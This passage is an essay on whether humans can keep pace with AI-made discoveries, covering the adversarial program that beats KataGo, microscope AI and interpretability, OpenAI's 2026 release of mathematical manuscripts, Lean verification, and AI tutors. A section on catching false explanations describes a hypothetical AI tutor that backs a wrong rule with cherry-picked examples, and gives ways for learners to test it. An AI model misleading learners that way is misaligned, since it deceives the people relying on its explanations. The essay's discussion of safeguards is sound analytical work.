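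The program that attacks KataGo beats it almost every time but loses to human amateurs because, apart from this attack, it plays badly. Wang and colleagues discovered this by having people play against the program. Its games against KataGo would not reveal the weakness, so someone who saw only those wins could easily take the program for a master and copy its moves against people.

Go players can do this kind of checking with their study tools. Players of the network game could also try their own moves, but they never met a network where the strategy was the wrong choice. Brinkmann and colleagues found that taking the largest immediate gain scored higher in about 9 per cent of the networks they generated, and they left these networks out after they confused people in a pilot. Including them in a final round would show whether players who had learned to accept losses could also tell when they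 shouldn't.

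## Could translation let people keep up with machine discoveries?

Professional Go players have had good study tools since 2017, but the tools have clearly improved only about the first 50 moves of their games. In mathematics, one company released hundreds of machine-made results on a single day in October 2026. At that pace, people could fall behind even if they can eventually learn any particular discovery.

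Keeping up could mean performing as well as the machine, checking its results, or understanding the main ideas behind them. A person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a mathematician can check a proof line by line without seeing why anyone would think of it, and a chess player can understand a program's strategy and still lose to it.

### Microscope AI

The most ambitious hope for translation is what Chris Olah calls microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. People would train a model to predict data rather than to act, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with that knowledge.

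He explains the idea with Google Translate. Users normally enter a sentence and get a translation. A microscope would instead give them access to the knowledge of languages that the system must contain. This approach is attractive for safety because the machine takes no actions of its own, so people don't have to rely on it to act well.

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed microscope AI among the open problems of their field. They reason that if an AI outperforms the tools people have designed for a science, it probably represents something about the world that people don't know. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about biology in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that AI predictions about DNA and proteins often give people no biological insight, though he thinks recent papers show that interpretability can help.

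Faucett and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they used a network to find a measurement of particle jets that physicists had overlooked. But they chose it from a list already expressed in terms physicists use, and most sciences have no such list.

### Performing as well as the machine

People who use a machine directly will probably outperform people who stop to learn from it. According to Hubinger, Olah also thinks microscopes are unlikely to be competitive, and he puts most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, such as looking for faults in a model before its release. He thinks microscopes might still be viable if machine learning researchers came to value understanding above benchmark scores, or if the leading developers were so far ahead that they could accept the delay. Neither condition would make translation faster, and the second would help only while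 the lead lasted.

Translation doesn't always reduce performance. Lu and colleagues' two-line formula trained robots as well as the network it replaced, but a computer still evaluated the formula. When people had to carry out translated advice themselves, flowcharts and kitchen tips closed only 17 to 52 per cent of the gap to the best possible result.

A narrower version of the hope applies to world models, which describe how something behaves, but not to policies, which determine what to do. If people discard the parts of a world model they can't understand, the rest is still true and useful. The jet measurement, for example, was worth having even though it didn't capture everything the network used. But a policy with parts missing may lose the game at the first position where they are needed.

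This is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't help people perform as well as machines. The rules of chess are a complete and exact world model that a child can learn, yet no grandmaster can use them to work out the 549-move checkmate. Some world models may also be hard to simplify. If a protein predictor relies on thousands of small regularities, as the Llama models do in arithmetic, the part a person could learn might predict very little.

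So there is little reason to expect people to match machines unaided, except where the translated algorithm is short and easy to carry out.

Translated knowledge can also help people do harm. At first only a program could carry out the attack on KataGo, but once Kellin Pelrine had learned it, other players used it against several more programs. This does little damage in Go, but a translated method concerning pathogens or computer security could do a lot. Amodei replies that looking inside models could also show what dangerous knowledge they contain, and might let developers block the tricks people use to extract it. Developers could do this in private, however, so his reply supports looking inside models more than it supports publishing the findings.

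Olah accepts that understanding models will probably help people build more powerful ones, but he is willing to bet that the benefits of deliberate design outweigh this related downside.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, covering 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems, and that an average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. At that rate, all 372 would take about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks of continuous running, not counting the failures.

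People take much longer to read the results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. The abstracts alone fill about 40 pages, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Some of the proofs were also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times counted 127 problems with Lean code at release, or 34 per cent of the 372. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, though it may have been counting something slightly different. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

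Nobody seems to have published a count of the manuscripts that people have checked or explained, but partial evidence suggests it is low. When Xie examined the repository in October, its catalogue of Lean proofs still marked their review status as "unchecked". Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

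The manuscripts contain mistakes. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the proofs without Lean code.

### Verified but not understood

A proof is verified when a person or a computer has checked that each step follows. People understand it when they can explain why it works and use its ideas elsewhere. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how large the gap between verification and understanding can be.

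In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said "the paper is not written for humans".

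Rewriting the paper might not be enough, because the paper may not be a faithful translation of the verified Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge showed that the code doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who works through all 166 pages of the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

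Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a more extreme case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with only a short explanatory note. Even if the claim holds up, nobody will read a proof that long from start to finish.

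People may not need to keep up, because someone checking a Lean proof has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and trust a small program that checks the rest. Mathematicians had reasons to want this long before language models. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check the proof.

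Checking machine discoveries is therefore the best-supported way for people to keep up with them, at least in mathematics. Similar software could prove that a network controlling a machine will never make it exceed a safe speed, even if nobody understands the network. But someone has to state exactly what the software should prove. Lean can't check the claim that a drug is safe for most patients, because that depends on what happens to patients.

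### The backlog

Experts need time to understand machine discoveries, while making them takes less and less computing. Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to explain the three working lines of c14, while an average result from OpenAI's model took about three hours of computing.

A simple calculation shows what happens when results arrive faster than people can digest them. Let *B*(0) be the number of results waiting at the start, *r* the number that arrive each month, and *d* the number that people digest each month. After *t* months, the number waiting is

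*B*(*t*) = *B*(0) + (*r* − *d*)*t*.

Suppose we start with the 372 families. The other figures in this table are invented:

| Arrive per month | Digested per month | Waiting after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 252 |
| 30 | 10 | 612 |
| 30 | 20 | 492 |
| 30 | 60 | 12 |

If no new results arrived, experts who digest ten a month would clear the backlog in just over three years. If 30 more arrive each month, they will never clear it, and doubling the number of experts would only slow its growth. The rate of arrival may also increase. If people now digest results as fast as they arrive, and the rate then doubles every year, making translation ten times as fast would let them keep up for only about 3.3 years.

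The number of mathematicians isn't obviously the limit. More than 8,000 signed an open letter from Fields medallists criticising how AI companies approach mathematics, which would make over 20 for each family. But few of them could follow any particular paper, and they have their own research to do.

Experts could also be selective. If only one result in ten contains an idea worth learning, the backlog has about 37 such results and three more arrive each month. Experts who digest ten a month would then clear it in less than six months. But it is hard to find that tenth without reading everything, since the solution to a famous problem may not be important. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude. Liu points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

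### Machines as translators

If machines are causing the backlog, they might also help clear it. Xie tried this on 38 of the 372 families. For each family, an AI system read the source and usually picked out up to three new lemmas, constructions or methods of proof. It traced how the proof used them and looked for earlier work on the same ideas.

One of these ideas may already have led to a new result. A manuscript in the release proves that circuits with only three layers of logic gates must be very large to solve certain problems. Xie reports using one of its lemmas to get a similar result for any fixed number of layers, with the proof to follow in a separate paper. But Xie's survey doesn't certify the original proofs, and nobody compiled any Lean code for it, so some of the extracted ideas may rest on mistakes.

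Machine help is even harder to avoid when people study the inside of a large language model. Amodei writes that researchers at Anthropic found more than 30 million features, or internal concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. A person who spent one minute describing each feature would need about 250 years of full-time work, so an AI system wrote the descriptions. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

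These descriptions are the same for every reader. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a model estimates what its user knows and teaches accordingly. For example, a Nim tutor might notice that a learner is struggling with binary numbers and suggest splitting the heaps into fours, twos and ones instead. Adapting the lesson could also keep each step small enough to learn, which seems to have helped in the sorting experiments.

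It is unclear how well this would work. Grandmasters in a 2025 study by Schut and colleagues, and players in another by Brinkmann and colleagues that year, seem to have learned from stronger machines, but only from their moves, not through conversation. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, also from 2025, the language models' explanations weren't yet good enough for teaching.

The undated post *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* describes a project that found current interpretability methods not very useful for human-AI collaboration. The post's author was more interested in AI tutors but had trouble finding tasks where AI outperforms people, apart from a few obvious ones such as chess.

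Mathematics now offers many more such tasks. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians a manuscript and an AI tutor, give another group only the manuscript, and allow both the same number of hours. They could then take everything away and ask each person to prove a variation of the result.

### Catching a false explanation

A tutor's explanation can be wrong and still fit every example the tutor gives. Suppose a tutor claims that the player to move in Nim loses whenever the total number of counters is even, and shows that 3, 5, 6 is lost (14 counters) and 4, 5, 6 is won (15 counters). The rule is false, because 3, 4, 5 has 12 counters and the player to move wins. But every lost position does have an even total, so the rule gives the correct result for 320 of the 512 three-heap positions. The tutor could choose hundreds of examples from those without exposing the mistake.

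The learner can protect themselves by choosing the test cases. The false rule fails on 37.5 per cent of positions, so it has about a 10 per cent chance of passing a test on five positions picked at random, and less than a 1 per cent chance on ten. The learner should write down what the rule predicts before seeing the answer, and should get the answer from a source other than the tutor, such as the printed table.

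Random tests are less likely to catch a subtler mistake. A rule that fails in 1 per cent of cases has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. Looking for cases where two possible explanations disagree works better, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared the clock and pizza formulas. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show how the machine works. Finding that out requires interventions like the ablations on the addition networks.

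A second model can also look for mistakes. Liu describes OSVerify, a tool that uses one AI agent to suggest possible errors in a proof and another to check whether they are real. Liu reports that it found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that in another paper it found an error three leading models had missed over 12 rounds of review. These are the developers' own results, but a person can often confirm a specific error much faster than they could check the whole proof.

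The critic and the tutor may share blind spots. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by what each proof cites. Across different models, AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs. This is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation, although it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

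### Grasping the main ideas

The best evidence that people can absorb the ideas in machine proofs comes from a single problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the core technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

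They had evidently understood the proof well enough to use it on a new case. Mathematicians have explained other machine results too, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But these results received far more attention than most. Assigning nine explainers to each of the 372 families would mean filling 3,348 assignments.

Specialists may already have much of the vocabulary they need to understand machine discoveries. In a survey of 38 families, Xie repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings and did not identify a new foundational theory in any family. However, Xie chose the families for their fame, and the judgements of novelty are provisional. The study of Euclid is less encouraging, because AI proofs were more likely to diverge from human ones when a proposition needed a more complex proof. If that holds for research mathematics, the results that most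 need explaining may also be the least familiar.

Keeping up also depends largely on whether anyone has a reason to do the translation. Players in Brinkmann and colleagues' study copied a strategy because they could see it scoring higher, but the benefit of understanding a proof may not show until years later. Liu argues that the people who explain an AI-assisted proof add more to human understanding than those who obtained the proof or built the tools. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone now harms mathematics.

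The companies could do more of the work of helping people understand the results. Axiom, a start-up, aims to publish proofs that people can read alongside versions that a computer can check, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on the present one. With that kind of help, people can probably grasp the main ideas of the results they choose to study, but at the rates of the past year, those will be a small share of what machines find.
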